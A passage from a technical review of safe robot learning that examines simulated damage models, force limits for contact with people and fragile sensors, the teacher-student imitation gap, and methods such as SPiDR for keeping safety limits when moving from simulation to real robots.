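GR00T would get a high ordinary success score on the stove task, though it caused damage in almost every successful trial. Safe completion can also miss harm, because it counts harmless and destructive failures the same. In the task of moving an object to the microwave, every trial GR00T completed was safe, but average health over all trials was only about 29 out of 100, so the failed attempts must have done a lot of damage.

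How serious these results are depends on the damage thresholds. The published settings include none for a stove, so the default of 30 may have applied. In that case, gripping the knob with 16 newtons per finger would count as damage, even though it wouldn't harm a real stove. The samples are also small. The paper reports 30 trials per task, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which suggests there were 25. The robot would then have completed the stove task safely in two trials.

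### Fewer accidents on a real arm

The hardware test used a Franka Panda arm and two tasks, shelving a cereal box among fragile objects and pouring water near a laptop. The researchers compared two policies, with 20 trials each.

| | Ordinary demonstrations | Demonstrations filtered for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 70% | 75% |
| Completed safely | 5% | 65% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 75% | 15% |

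Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 trials to 3, which is too large a difference to put down to luck. (The paper calls this a 60% reduction, but that is the difference in percentage points. Relative to the starting rate it is 80%.)

However, neither policy was trained with the damage penalty. Both learned by imitating people who steered a simulated robot. The first policy learned from recordings in which people saw only ordinary video. For the second, the researchers combined these recordings with others in which people saw live health bars, then discarded every recording in which any object's health fell below 95. The test therefore shows that DamageSim can be used to select good examples for a robot to copy. It's still unknown whether a policy trained by trial and error against the penalty would be as careful on a real arm. Trial and error can find movements that score well only because of a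 flaw in the formula, while a person giving a demonstration is unlikely to find them.

The researchers judged the real trials by eye, looking for toppled objects, breakage and spills. These accidents matter most in a home and are easy to see. But the trials don't test whether a wineglass breaks at the load DamageSim assumes, because a much cruder score that recorded only falls and spills might have filtered the demonstrations almost as well.

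### Thresholds set by hand

Some of DamageSim's settings look arbitrary. A beer bottle has the same threshold as a wineglass, 15, while a wine bottle has 50 and a coffee cup 150. Λ is 100 for the wineglass, so the glass is unharmed at a load of 15 and destroyed at 16. For the robot, α is 0.01, so a 5,000-newton impact counts as a load of 50, below the robot's threshold of 70. Training with these settings would barely penalize a policy for hard impacts to the arm.

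*ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) criticises *OopsieVerse* because its damage thresholds come from manual annotation and stay the same wherever the robot grips the object. *ManiPhysicsBench* calculates a threshold for each grasp, using a library of 91 objects with shapes and material properties, mostly from published measurements. After a simulated trial, a program takes the position and direction of the robot's grip, applies a growing force to a detailed model of the object, and finds the smallest force that causes damage. If the robot gripped harder than that, the object counts as damaged. Doing this after the trial avoids the extra computation needed to simulate stress during it.

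The force an egg can withstand depends heavily on how damage is defined. In published tests, half-shells broke at about 35 newtons when pressed on the side and about 50 at the pointed end. Park and colleagues' model predicted 38 and 58 without being fitted to those tests. Yet the typical threshold in their benchmark is only 5 newtons per finger, because they count the first crack on the inside of the shell, under the gripper pad, as damage. They chose this criterion partly because an egg with even a hairline crack fails US grading standards. A limit of 35 newtons would be more sensible for a cook about to break the egg into a pan.

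With these thresholds, ten vision-language-action models completed an average of 48.3% of tasks on one robot, but only 13.5% without damage. These averages exclude tougher objects such as walnuts. GR00T N1.7, a newer version of the model in the *OopsieVerse* test, moved the egg successfully in 75% of trials but cracked it every time.

One cause of damage is that training data often record the gripper only as open or closed, so the models tend to close it almost fully on everything. In the simulator, each finger presses with about 1 newton for every millimetre that the object stops it short of its target. A target 8 millimetres inside an eggshell therefore gives about 8 newtons, enough to crack it. A different controller would produce different forces. When the researchers halved or doubled the controller's stiffness, the exact rates changed, but the models still completed tasks far more often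 than they completed them safely.

Park and colleagues have better evidence for their thresholds, but their method covers only gripping. It does not model drops or impacts, which are central to *OopsieVerse*, and they have not compared its results with damage done by a real robot.

### Whether approximate damage is good enough

Balaji and colleagues accept that their damage models are approximations. They argue that precise calculations take a lot of computation and aren't needed to tell safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour. They also argue that users can start from a similar object's settings and adjust them, and they say their experiments show that the approximations are good enough.

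For many household accidents, doubling or halving the force threshold would probably not change which behaviour gets the penalty. A wineglass that falls off a shelf hits the floor with a force far above any plausible threshold, while the forces on a glass that stays on the shelf are far below it. The real-arm test involved accidents of this kind.

The argument is weaker for gripping fragile things, where the safe range is narrow. A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each of two fingers must press with at least 0.6 newtons to lift it, and Park and colleagues estimate that the shell starts to crack at about 5. DamageSim's default settings register damage only when each finger presses with at least 15 newtons, so a robot could grip with 12, crack the egg and get no penalty. Preventing this would require lowering the threshold to about a third of its default.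 An engineer who adjusts settings by watching the simulation could not tell that the default is too high, because a simulated egg looks the same at 4 newtons as at 12.

### Fragility from language and vision models

Balaji and colleagues suggest that language and vision models could set the parameters automatically, because such models can predict roughly which objects are fragile. Several groups tried related ideas in 2026.

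Park and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.6-Luna to find fragile objects in a set of robot demonstrations. They replaced the plain "closed" labels for those objects with gentler ones, calculated from estimates of the force needed to lift each object and, where available, the force that would damage it. A model retrained on this data kept the object intact in 64.3% of its successful trials, compared with 19.6% for the public version, but it completed only 38.9% of tasks, compared with 70.8%. The share of trials completed with the object intact rose from 13.9% to 25.0%. The two versions also differed in their training data and method, so the labels may not explain the whole change.

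The gains varied by object. Safe completion of the boiled-potato task rose from 0 to 58.3%, while the egg never survived a successful trial with either version. Paper cups and thin plastic cups didn't survive either, because they were labeled only "cup", which gave the retrained model no basis for treating a paper cup differently from a mug. The model still closed the gripper almost fully on a slippery ice cube, so it had not simply learned to grip everything weakly.

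*Exp-Force* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language models, which take both images and text, to estimate the smallest force that will lift the object in a photograph. This avoids having to predict when the object will break. Without examples, the models' estimates were too high, mainly because they underestimated the soft gripper's friction. For an open box of crackers, the estimate was 2.75 times too high, and the gripper crushed the box.

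The researchers then built a collection of 129 objects with measured lifting forces, which took about an hour of robot time. For each new object, the program finds a few similar ones in the collection and shows them to the model with their forces. The average error fell by 72%, to 0.43 newtons in the best case. On 30 new objects, the real robot chose an appropriate force 87% of the time, up from 63%. This is some of the best hardware evidence for the approach, though it concerns choosing a force before a grasp, not a training penalty. Even the smallest lifting force isn't always safe, since a heavy, slippery and fragile object may need more force than it can bear.

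### Harms without a damage model

A damage model covers only the harms that someone has written a formula for. DamageSim has none for scratches, stains or spoiled food. Its published liquid settings cover a robot, a camera and a laptop, so a robot that soaks a book gets no penalty unless an engineer adds one. RoboCasa has no heat or liquid damage, so a robot could leave a plastic bowl on a lit stove without the bowl losing any health. Ni and colleagues' distance penalty covers every object that moves, including ones nobody thought about, but it doesn't distinguish damage from harmless rearrangement. Engineers could use both, with a small penalty for disturbance and a larger one for damage.

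A vision-language model can also judge the robot's behaviour. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses one to score scenes against a written list of safety criteria, which replaces manual cost labels. Across five benchmarks, the method cut the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with *SafeVLA* and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. Part of the gain comes from a different training method, which prioritises recovery when the robot is close to an unsafe state and task reward otherwise.

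A written criterion such as "keep liquids away from books" takes much less work to produce than a damage formula, and a model that can interpret the scene may apply it to objects the engineer never listed. But the model works from images, and a rigid simulated egg looks the same whether the gripper presses with 2 newtons or 20. To detect that kind of harm, engineers still need to compare the simulator's forces with a threshold.

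## Contact force on people and on fragile fingertips

Some tasks require a robot to touch something fragile. A robot that takes a screw from a person's open palm will usually press on the hand, and one that pushes a peg into a hole strains the soft sensors on its own fingertips. If engineers penalise every contact equally, the robot may learn to avoid contact and never finish the task, so the penalty has to depend on the force of the contact.

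### Taking a screw from a person's palm

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a policy for the UR3e, a small industrial arm with a two-finger gripper, to pick small objects from a palm. The policy receives the positions of the gripper and the hand and the gripper's velocity. It does not receive the contact force, which enters only through the reward. When the gripper touches the hand with a force of F newtons, the safety term is

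50 − F

The paper gives separate formulas for forces below and above 50 newtons, but both simplify to this one. A touch of 10 newtons earns 40 points, and one of 70 newtons loses 20. The final version doubles these amounts.

Reaching the object also earns 500 points, so a robot that hits the hand with 100 newtons still gains 500 − 2 × 50 = 400 points. The safety term therefore makes gentle contact score higher than hard contact, but contact brings a net loss only above 300 newtons.

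With a reward only for reaching the object, the force exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of simulated episodes. Adding the safety term cut this to 13%. The final reward also encourages smooth movement, with large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it, and it brought the rate down to 0.2%. The robot succeeded in 87.7% of episodes according to the abstract, or 87.17% according to the results table. A Lagrangian method had the same violation rate but succeeded in only 55.6% of episodes. The violation rates rest on very few events, since the table lists one violation for each of these two methods in 1,000 episodes. (That would be 0.1%, so the count and the rate don't quite agree.)

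### International limits for contact with people

The most widely used limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, a standard for industrial robots, includes them unchanged, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The limits are based partly on a University of Mainz study that measured the point at which slowly applied pressure starts to hurt, in 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults. Each region has a maximum force and a maximum pressure. For contacts shorter than half a second, the limits are at least twice as high.

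The international limits therefore depend on the body part and the type of contact, whereas Mulkana and colleagues use 50 newtons throughout, a figure they take from earlier research. ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robots themselves, uses the same number to classify robots. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), a robot is Class I if its arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, its force is at most 50 newtons and its speed is at most 0.25 metres per second. The safety functions of Class I robots have to meet less strict reliability requirements.

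The standards also leave gaps. ISO 10218-2 excludes medical uses and personal healthcare, according to its scope statement, ISO's *Robotics* (2025). The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that most ISO/TS 15066 limits are preliminary, and found no standard for pinching and crushing by robot hands with several fingers.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, ISO/TS 15066 treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. The robot is slow enough if the collision puts no more energy than that into the tissue:

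½ × (m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)) × v² ≤ F²/2k

Here m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, and v is the speed at impact. If the hand lies on a table and cannot move away, m_H can be treated as infinite and the left side becomes the robot's whole kinetic energy, ½m_R v². Zanella and colleagues recommend this stricter version for trapped body parts, which the specification does not model separately.

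### What a rigid hand leaves out

The simulated hand in *ContactRL* is a flat, rigid 0.5-kilogram plate with no tissue stiffness, so the calculated force depends on the time step, as in any rigid contact. At the simulator's apparent rate of 60 steps a second, accelerating a free hand from rest to 0.5 metres per second in one step requires 0.5 × 0.5 × 60 = 15 newtons. At 240 steps a second, the same contact would require 60 newtons and count as a violation.

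The plate also doesn't measure pressure. Seven newtons spread over a square centimetre of palm is a light touch, but if the gripper pushes down on a screw whose edge touches 2 square millimetres of skin, the same force produces 350 newtons per square centimetre. The survey of robot hands cites impact tests on the shoulder muscle in which the threshold was about 168 newtons for a wedge and 272 for a cylinder.

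Pain and injury can also depend on how far and how fast the tissue deforms. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) adds that predicting the load from a particular robot requires a model of its mechanics, its controller and how the contact develops. The 0.2% rate therefore means that a simulated force rarely passed 50 newtons, but it can't be used to estimate how many handovers would hurt.

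### The energy filter and the real arm

For the real arm, Mulkana and colleagues added a filter between the policy and the motors that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. With the mass they use, 0.93 kilograms, this is a speed limit of √(2 × 0.30 / 0.93) = 0.80 metres per second, over three times the Class I limit. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter reduces it and keeps the direction. A second component smooths out jitter.

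The researchers argue that the energy limit of 0.30 joules guarantees a force below 50 newtons. By the spring formula, this holds for a hand trapped on a table only if the hand's stiffness is below 4.2 newtons per millimetre. At 40 newtons per millimetre, the peak force would be √(2 × 40,000 × 0.30) = 155 newtons. A free hand with the same stiffness and a mass of 0.5 kilograms would absorb about a third of the energy, and the peak would still be 92 newtons.

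The mass of 0.93 kilograms may also be too low. ISO/TS 15066 counts half of the robot's moving mass plus whatever it carries. For an arm with 8 kilograms of moving parts, that would give 4.9 kilograms and an energy of 1.6 joules at the filter's top speed. (Zanella and colleagues note that this rule is often too cautious.)

The real arm took five kinds of object from the palms of 12 people in 360 trials. The measured force stayed below 10 newtons in every trial and below 7 in 95% of them, and most peaks were under 3. The sensor sits in the wrist, behind the gripper, and takes a reading every 4 milliseconds, so it could miss part of a very short impact, including the force that stops the gripper itself.

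The filter was on in every real trial, so the results don't show how the policy would have behaved alone. The filter certainly capped the gripper's speed, but the cap probably doesn't explain why the forces were so low. In the spring model, peak force is proportional to speed. If a collision at 0.80 metres per second would produce 50 newtons or more, a peak below 10 newtons means the gripper was moving at less than 0.16 metres per second when it made contact. In that case the cap was not active at contact, and the forces were low because the policy slowed the gripper on its final approach, perhaps with help from the smoothing.

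The participants may have helped too, since the researchers had told them to be careful and some moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup. In separate accuracy tests, half of the arm's movements ended more than a centimetre from the target.

The filter matters most when the policy issues a bad command. In simulation with random variation added to the commands, the policy alone produced occasional bursts of speed late in the approach, and the filter removed them. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, studied the same combination of training and filtering with an arm that navigates a maze by touch. Training with energy limits made the policy use less energy but could not guarantee that it would stay within the limits. A filter guaranteed that, but on its own it can disrupt a policy that has not learned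 to work within the limits, so they recommend using both.

### Protecting a soft fingertip

Dang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HydroShear*, used a contact penalty to protect the robot's fingertips. Each finger has a GelSight Mini sensor, which is a soft gel pad with a camera behind it. The camera tracks dots in the gel that shift when something drags the surface sideways. The robot uses this information, without any view of the scene, to insert a peg, pack a block into a bin, shelve a book and pull open a drawer.

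For the three insertion tasks, the penalty at each step is a weight times the sum of the contact forces between the held object and its surroundings. When the researchers penalised contact from the start, the robot avoided touching the goal and never completed the task. The published reward for peg insertion suggests a reason. If distances are in metres, the robot receives about 0.027 more reward per step with the peg at its goal than with the peg 10 centimetres away. At the paper's penalty weight of 0.001, pressing on the socket with 30 newtons incurs a penalty of 0.03, so an unskilled robot gets more reward by staying away from the socket.

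Dang and colleagues therefore use a schedule like the quiet robot dog's, with a penalty weight of zero until the robot can do the task and 0.001 after that. They also multiply the penalty by 0.001 whenever the peg is centred over the socket. The robot is still penalised 0.03 for pushing on the rim with 30 newtons, but almost nothing for the same push while the peg slides into the hole.

The fingers hold the peg only through the gel, so when the socket pushes on the peg, it also loads the gel. The force on the peg is therefore a good proxy for strain on the sensor, except when a centred peg jams, because the penalty is then close to zero.

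On the real robot, policies trained without the penalty hit the socket hard, repeated the same movement and damaged the gel. With the penalty, the robot made controlled contact and searched for the hole. The paper gives no count of torn pads and no measured contact forces, so the evidence that the penalty protects the gel comes from the researchers' observations. The evidence for task performance is much stronger, with 112 successes in 120 real trials, compared with 73 for the best alternative way of simulating the sensor.

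### Learning from a teacher that receives the forces

Some robots can measure the force they need to limit. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025), Lin, Zhang and colleagues trained an arm with a force sensor to push a block. The policy receives a signal when the force reaches 50 newtons, and each step above that level is penalized 0.2 points. The penalty is the same at 51 newtons as at 500, but the signal lets the robot react when it pushes too hard.

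Most robot hands lack such sensors. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DexGrasp-Zero*, trained one policy to grasp objects with several different hands, using a squared penalty:

−0.5 × Σ max(0, fᵢ − f₀)²

Here fᵢ is the contact force on part i of the hand and f₀ is a threshold. If the threshold is 2 newtons, a finger part that presses with 6 newtons gets a penalty of 0.5 × 4² = 8 points, while three parts that press with 2 newtons each get none. Every part that touches the object also earns 1 point, so the robot scores highest with many light contacts. A contact lowers the total score once its force exceeds the threshold by about 1.4 newtons.

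The real hands cannot measure these forces, so Wu and colleagues use teacher-student training, which has four steps:

1. They train a teacher by reinforcement learning in simulation. It receives privileged information, including the force on each part of the hand, and learns to stop squeezing once its grip is firm.
2. They create a student that starts as a copy of the teacher but has no force inputs. It has a memory of the last five time steps, a quarter of a second.
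3. They show both policies the same simulated situations and adjust the student until its commands are close to the teacher's.
4. They continue training the student with rewards, then run it on the real hands.

The student can use its memory to make up for some of the missing information. If it has commanded a finger to keep closing and the finger has stopped moving, the finger is probably touching something.

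On three real hands, the student lifted and held unfamiliar objects in 82% of 150 trials. In many of the failures, the hand closed on a small object without a secure hold and lifted too soon, because it had no signal that the grip was incomplete. The researchers did not measure grip force, and the wine glass among their test objects was plastic, so the results don't show whether the penalty made the real hands gentler.

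### Ten identical boxes

Memory helps only if the robot's readings contain some trace of the missing information. Suppose a robot places boxes on a shelf, and one in ten holds glass but looks and weighs the same as the others. Placing a box quickly earns 1 extra point, but if the box holds glass, the glass breaks and the robot loses B points. A robot that cannot tell the boxes apart earns an average of 1 − 0.1B points per box by being quick and 0 by being slow, so it should slow down only if B is greater than 10.

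A teacher that receives the contents of each box as privileged information places nine boxes quickly and the one with glass slowly, for an average of 0.9 points with nothing broken. The student gets identical readings for all ten boxes, but the right answer is "quick" for nine of them and "slow" for one. If it learns to match these proportions, it randomly chooses "quick" 90% of the time and breaks the glass in 90% of the boxes that contain it.

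| Behaviour | Average points, B = 5 | Average points, B = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Student that copies the proportions | 0.45 | −3.6 |
| Always quick | 0.5 | −4 |
| Always slow | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty for breakage is 50, the copying student does far worse than a robot that places every box slowly, even though its teacher never broke anything. A student that averages the commands instead would place every box at nearly full speed and might break the glass every time.

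*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the difference between teacher and student the imitation gap and attributes it to this kind of "policy averaging". In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) give a condition under which the gap disappears: given the student's readings, the teacher's extra information must not affect the teacher's action. The boxes do not meet this condition, so more training data or a larger network cannot help.

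Even small mismatches can matter over a long task. Mammadov and colleagues quote a bound on how much return the student can lose,

2√2 R_max √ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest possible reward per step, ε measures the mismatch between the two policies' actions and γ is the discount factor. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a mismatch of one in a million still allows a loss of 28 points, when the highest possible return is 100. This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

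### Closing the imitation gap

One remedy is to let the student learn from the penalty as well as from the teacher. *IGDrivSim* (2024), a study of simulated driving, supplements the usual imitation training with a reward term that penalises unsafe behaviour. In the box example, the student would then be penalised for the glass it breaks and learn to be slow when B is 50. The fourth step in *DexGrasp-Zero* serves a similar purpose.

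*HydroShear* trains its student from scratch by reinforcement learning, without any copying, and gives the contact forces only to the critic. In the box example, such a critic would predict a large loss for placing a box of glass quickly and a small gain for placing any other box quickly. The student cannot distinguish the glass from the other boxes, so training pushes it towards the action that is best on average.

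Mammadov and colleagues instead change the teacher. They train two networks to convert the teacher's and the student's readings into a common description that keeps only what both contain, and the teacher acts only on that description. They don't train these networks on the reward, because that would push them to let useful private information back in. In their simulated tasks, this method reduced the gap and beat the methods they compared it with. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), which proposes a similar method, warns that changing the reward instead can prevent the teacher from learning the task or encourage it to exploit flaws in the reward.

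This approach suits hidden costs well because engineers can still penalise damage that depends on information the teacher doesn't have. A teacher that cannot see into the boxes still loses 50 points whenever it breaks the glass, so it learns to handle every box slowly, and the student can copy that behaviour exactly.

None of these remedies lets the student match the teacher's 0.9 points, because the student still lacks information about what is in each box. The robot might be able to get that information, for example by shaking each box gently. If shaking reveals the glass and lowers the score by 0.2 points, the robot earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average, more than it can earn without checking. But an ordinary teacher never demonstrates shaking, because it already has the information. Mammadov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to turn to see obstacles beside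 it, while its teacher sees in every direction and never turns.

An injury such as a healing fracture can be hard to detect. The policy in *ContactRL* receives only the position of a hand, so it treats an injured hand like any other, and the Mainz pain thresholds come from healthy adults. If one hand in a thousand is injured and a quick pickup earns 1 extra point, training will favour the slower movement only if the penalty for hurting that hand is more than 1,000 points.

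## Safety limits kept in simulation and broken on the real robot

Suppose a robot trains on five equally likely simulated floors, and its average penalty must not exceed 5. It walks well on four of the floors, with a penalty of 0, and slips on the fifth, with a penalty of 20. The average is 20 / 5 = 4, so the robot stays within the limit. But if the real robot walks on a floor like the fifth, its penalty is 20, four times the limit.

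*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports policies that met a safety limit in simulation and broke it on two real robots. Ordinary domain randomization is prone to this failure because it trains a policy on the average over many simulated worlds, and a policy can meet a limit on average while breaking it in some of them. The paper's training method, also called SPiDR, penalizes the policy for entering situations where simulators predict different outcomes.

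Good task performance in simulation is weak evidence of safety. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested household manipulation policies in simulation and on a real Franka arm. Between 6% and 21% of successful trials broke a safety rule, and two policies with almost the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often they broke one. The simulated and real results agreed only partly, so the researchers treat simulation as a useful but imperfect guide to real safety problems. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, which may explain part of the difference.

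### A small error in every simulated world

A policy can break its limit even if every simulated world is close to reality. In an example by As and colleagues, a robot chooses between two actions. Either may lead to a state in which the robot earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, entering that state adds 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 to the total cost. The table shows the example with an error of 5 percentage points and a budget of 54.45.

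| | Chance of entering, simulated | Chance of entering, real | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 55% | 60% | 54.45 | 59.4 |
| Second action | 50% | 55% | 49.5 | 54.45 |

In simulation, the first action earns more reward and stays just within the safety limit, so the robot learns to choose it. On the real robot, that action exceeds the limit, and only the second action is safe. Training in more simulated worlds does not help if they all contain the same error.

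Training a policy on a wider range of simulated conditions may not be enough to keep it within its safety limit. In a simulated race car experiment, As and colleagues widened the training range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still broke its limit in the test environment.

A policy whose cost reaches the limit in simulation has no margin for errors like these. The four-legged robot Raibo stayed within its torque limit outdoors, but its cost in simulation was only a twenty-fifth of that limit.

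### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues prove that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term for the mismatch in dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next:

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + (γL / (1 − γ)) × D(π)

C_sim(π) is the cost of policy π averaged over the simulated worlds. D(π) is the average distance between the next state in simulation and the next state in reality, over the situations the policy reaches in simulation. L is the most that the future real cost can change per unit of difference in state, and γ is the discount factor. The factor γ / (1 − γ) accounts for errors that accumulate over many steps.

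The mismatch term D depends on the policy, so a robot can reduce it by avoiding situations that the simulator predicts badly. If the simulated penalty plus D stays within the safety limit, the real penalty does too.

The bound becomes very loose when a tiny difference in position has large consequences. Suppose a plate stays on a counter if the robot releases it 1 millimetre inside the tipping point, but falls, at a cost of 100, if released 1 millimetre beyond it. L is then at least 100 / 2 = 50 per millimetre. With L = 50 and γ = 0.99, an average prediction error of 0.01 millimetres gives a mismatch term of 99 × 50 × 0.01 = 49.5. If the cost jumps at an exact point, as it often does when contact is involved, no finite L exists and the proof does not apply.

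### Disagreement among simulators

Engineers cannot calculate D or L without data from the real robot. SPiDR replaces the mismatch term with a quantity that they can calculate in simulation:

1. The policy issues a command in one simulated world, and the simulator calculates the cost and the next state.
2. Several other simulators, with different friction, mass or motor strength, start from the same state and apply the same command.
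3. The program calculates the variance of their predictions for each part of the state, such as a position or a speed, and adds the variances to get v.
4. Training uses c + λv as the cost of the step, where c is the original cost and λ (lambda) is a weight. The first world then continues from its own next state.

On the five floors, suppose a long step makes the foot slip sideways at 0.5 metres per second on the slippery floor and not at all on the others. The mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04. The penalty has to be 16 to cover the gap between the average cost of 4 and the possible real cost of 20, so λ must be 16 / 0.04 = 400. If a shorter step slips at 0.1 metres per second on the slippery floor, the variance is 0.0016 and the penalty is 0.64. With the penalty added, the long step's cost is 20, which exceeds the budget, so the robot has to learn the shorter step.

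In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the policy within its limit, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly. The disagreement between simulators can also include information the policy doesn't receive. In one task, As and colleagues trained a policy to swing up a pole on a cart from camera images alone, but computed the penalty from the exact simulated state.

(The published theory is more cautious than it needs to be. It adds γL / (1 − γ) times the mismatch to the cost of every step, although the bound requires that factor only once, for the whole episode. With γ = 0.99, this makes the penalty 100 times larger than necessary. The error is on the safe side, and in practice the researchers choose λ by testing.)

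### Trials on a race car and a Unitree Go1

Yarden As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and the four-legged Unitree Go1. For each method, they trained policies from five random starting points, then gave each policy five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. At each step inside an obstacle's boundary, the cost was the car's kinetic energy, so a fast collision had a much higher cost than a gentle one. Each step outside the arena had a cost of 1. A motion-capture system tracked the car.

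The Go1 had to follow speed commands. It received a penalty of 1 at every step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, because excessive leg movement can make the legs collide, which may cause a fall or serious damage.

| | Ordinary domain randomization | SPiDR |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in simulation | Within budget | Within budget |
| Cost on the real car | Far over budget | Within budget |
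| Cost on the real Go1 | Far over budget | Within budget |

The researchers published the costs measured on the real robots only as graphs. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of task reward between simulation and reality, so the extra caution did not make the robot noticeably worse at walking. On the car, SPiDR also did better at the task, because the ordinary policy often drove too fast and overshot the goal. Repeating the Go1 experiment with a different training algorithm gave similar results.

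A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget. On the car, As and colleagues tried budgets of 7.5 and 0 in simulation. Both lowered the real cost, but neither kept it within the original budget, partly because training could not find a policy with zero cost. A smaller budget also adds the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR adds more where the simulators' predictions differ.

The limits held on hardware partly because the researchers used hardware to choose λ. They started with a value that made the penalty about as large as the cost, tested the policy on the real robot, and lowered λ until the real cost was close to the budget. They report that the first deployment is safe if the initial λ is large enough. But nobody knows in advance how large that is, so an engineer who starts with too small a value will discover the mistake only when the real robot exceeds its limit.

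Both costs are also easy to measure. As and colleagues chose joint angles for the Go1 because the robot's sensors measure them reliably, and the car's cost depends on its position and speed, not on the force of a collision. The trials are good evidence that SPiDR can keep a robot within limits on its motion, but they did not test a limit on impact force or on the load inside a gearbox.

### Errors that all the simulators share

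SPiDR's guarantee holds only if the disagreement among simulators is large wherever the simulators are wrong. In a summary for the NeurIPS conference, As and colleagues call the disagreement "a good heuristic". In the paper, they prove that λv can cover the true error, but the proof needs several assumptions.

One assumption of the proof is that reality is close to the simulated range. The proof measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how likely each outcome is in two worlds. The divergence is infinite if an outcome is possible for the real robot but impossible in every simulated world. For example, the proof does not cover a real robot whose foot can lose its rubber sole if no simulated foot can.

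The proof also requires the simulators to disagree by at least some minimum amount in every situation. Halving this minimum doubles the factor that multiplies v, so a small minimum may require a very large λ. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, and its error terms grow with that number. A real robot's positions and speeds vary continuously, so the proof gives no usable value of λ for it.

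In the example with two actions, all the simulators share the same error. The simulated worlds are identical, so v reflects only the randomness in each action's outcome. It is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 for the first action and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, safe action, so the safe action gets a slightly larger penalty. Only a λ of 19.8 gives the right result. With a larger λ, both actions exceed the budget. With a λ of 10, the robot can still choose the first action about half the time, and its real cost is 56.9.

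Still, SPiDR has worked despite some shared errors. In a simulated test, As and colleagues trained a car with a simple model that ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground, then tested it in a more realistic simulator that included them. Of the methods they compared, only SPiDR met the limit, probably because fast, forceful movements increase both the disagreement and the error from the missing tyre forces. In the pole-and-cart task, v generally grew with the size of the command and peaked near the pole's unstable upright position. A penalty on v therefore encourages gentle driving even when no training simulator has the right physics.

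The penalty is less useful for impacts. Suppose a foot lands on simulated floors whose stiffness varies a hundredfold, so that the peak force varies tenfold. If the foot does not bounce and has stopped on every floor by the next command, the simulators predict almost exactly the same speed, and v is close to zero despite the difference in force. If the simulators all treat the floor as rigid and use the same time step, their predicted forces also match, but may all be wrong.

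*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies policies trained on a simplified model and deployed on the full system. Its guarantees cover systems in which one part affects another but not the reverse. A motor that drives a slow, light mechanism may come close to meeting this condition, but a robot that lands hard does not meet it, because the impact pushes back through the leg onto the motor.

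### Wrong dynamics and a wrong cost function

A simulator can be wrong about what happens or about how much harm results. Its dynamics are wrong if it predicts that a foot will grip when the foot will really slip. Its penalty function is wrong if it correctly predicts that a gripper will press on an egg with 12 newtons but assigns no penalty for this.

SPiDR's proof covers only errors in the dynamics, because it assumes that the simulator and reality have the same cost function. If the damage threshold for an egg is set too high, every simulator may correctly predict a crushing grip of 12 newtons and still assign it no cost. The real robot would then crack every egg and still meet its limit, as it did in simulation, because the same formula calculates the cost in both.

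A limit on contact force can violate the assumption even without a damage formula, because the force in a simulator with rigid contact depends on the time step. The same landing can therefore have a different cost in simulation than on the real floor. The car and the Go1 didn't have this problem because their costs depended only on position and speed, which have the same meaning in simulation and reality.

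| Error | Do the simulators disagree? | How engineers could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The real floor is as slippery as one of the simulated ones | Yes | Measure how far the feet slip |
| Every simulator leaves out tyre forces | Somewhat, during fast driving | Track the real car |
| Every simulator uses the wrong contact stiffness | Hardly at all | Measure the force of an impact |
| The damage threshold is too high | No | Load real objects until they break |

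Engineers could vary the damage threshold across simulated worlds, just as they vary friction. If the egg's threshold ranged from 3 to 15 newtons and the damage limit applied to the most fragile egg, the robot would have to grip with less than 3 newtons. This protects the real egg only if its threshold is within the range, so engineers would still have to test some real eggs.

### Training for the worst simulated world

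Robust training applies the limit to the worst simulated world instead of the average. On the five floors, the long step has a worst-case cost of 20, so a budget of 5 rules it out without any λ. The policy must solve

maximise min J_ξ(π) subject to max C_ξ(π) ≤ d

where ξ (xi) is a simulated world, J_ξ(π) and C_ξ(π) are the policy's reward and cost in that world, and the minimum and maximum are over all worlds.

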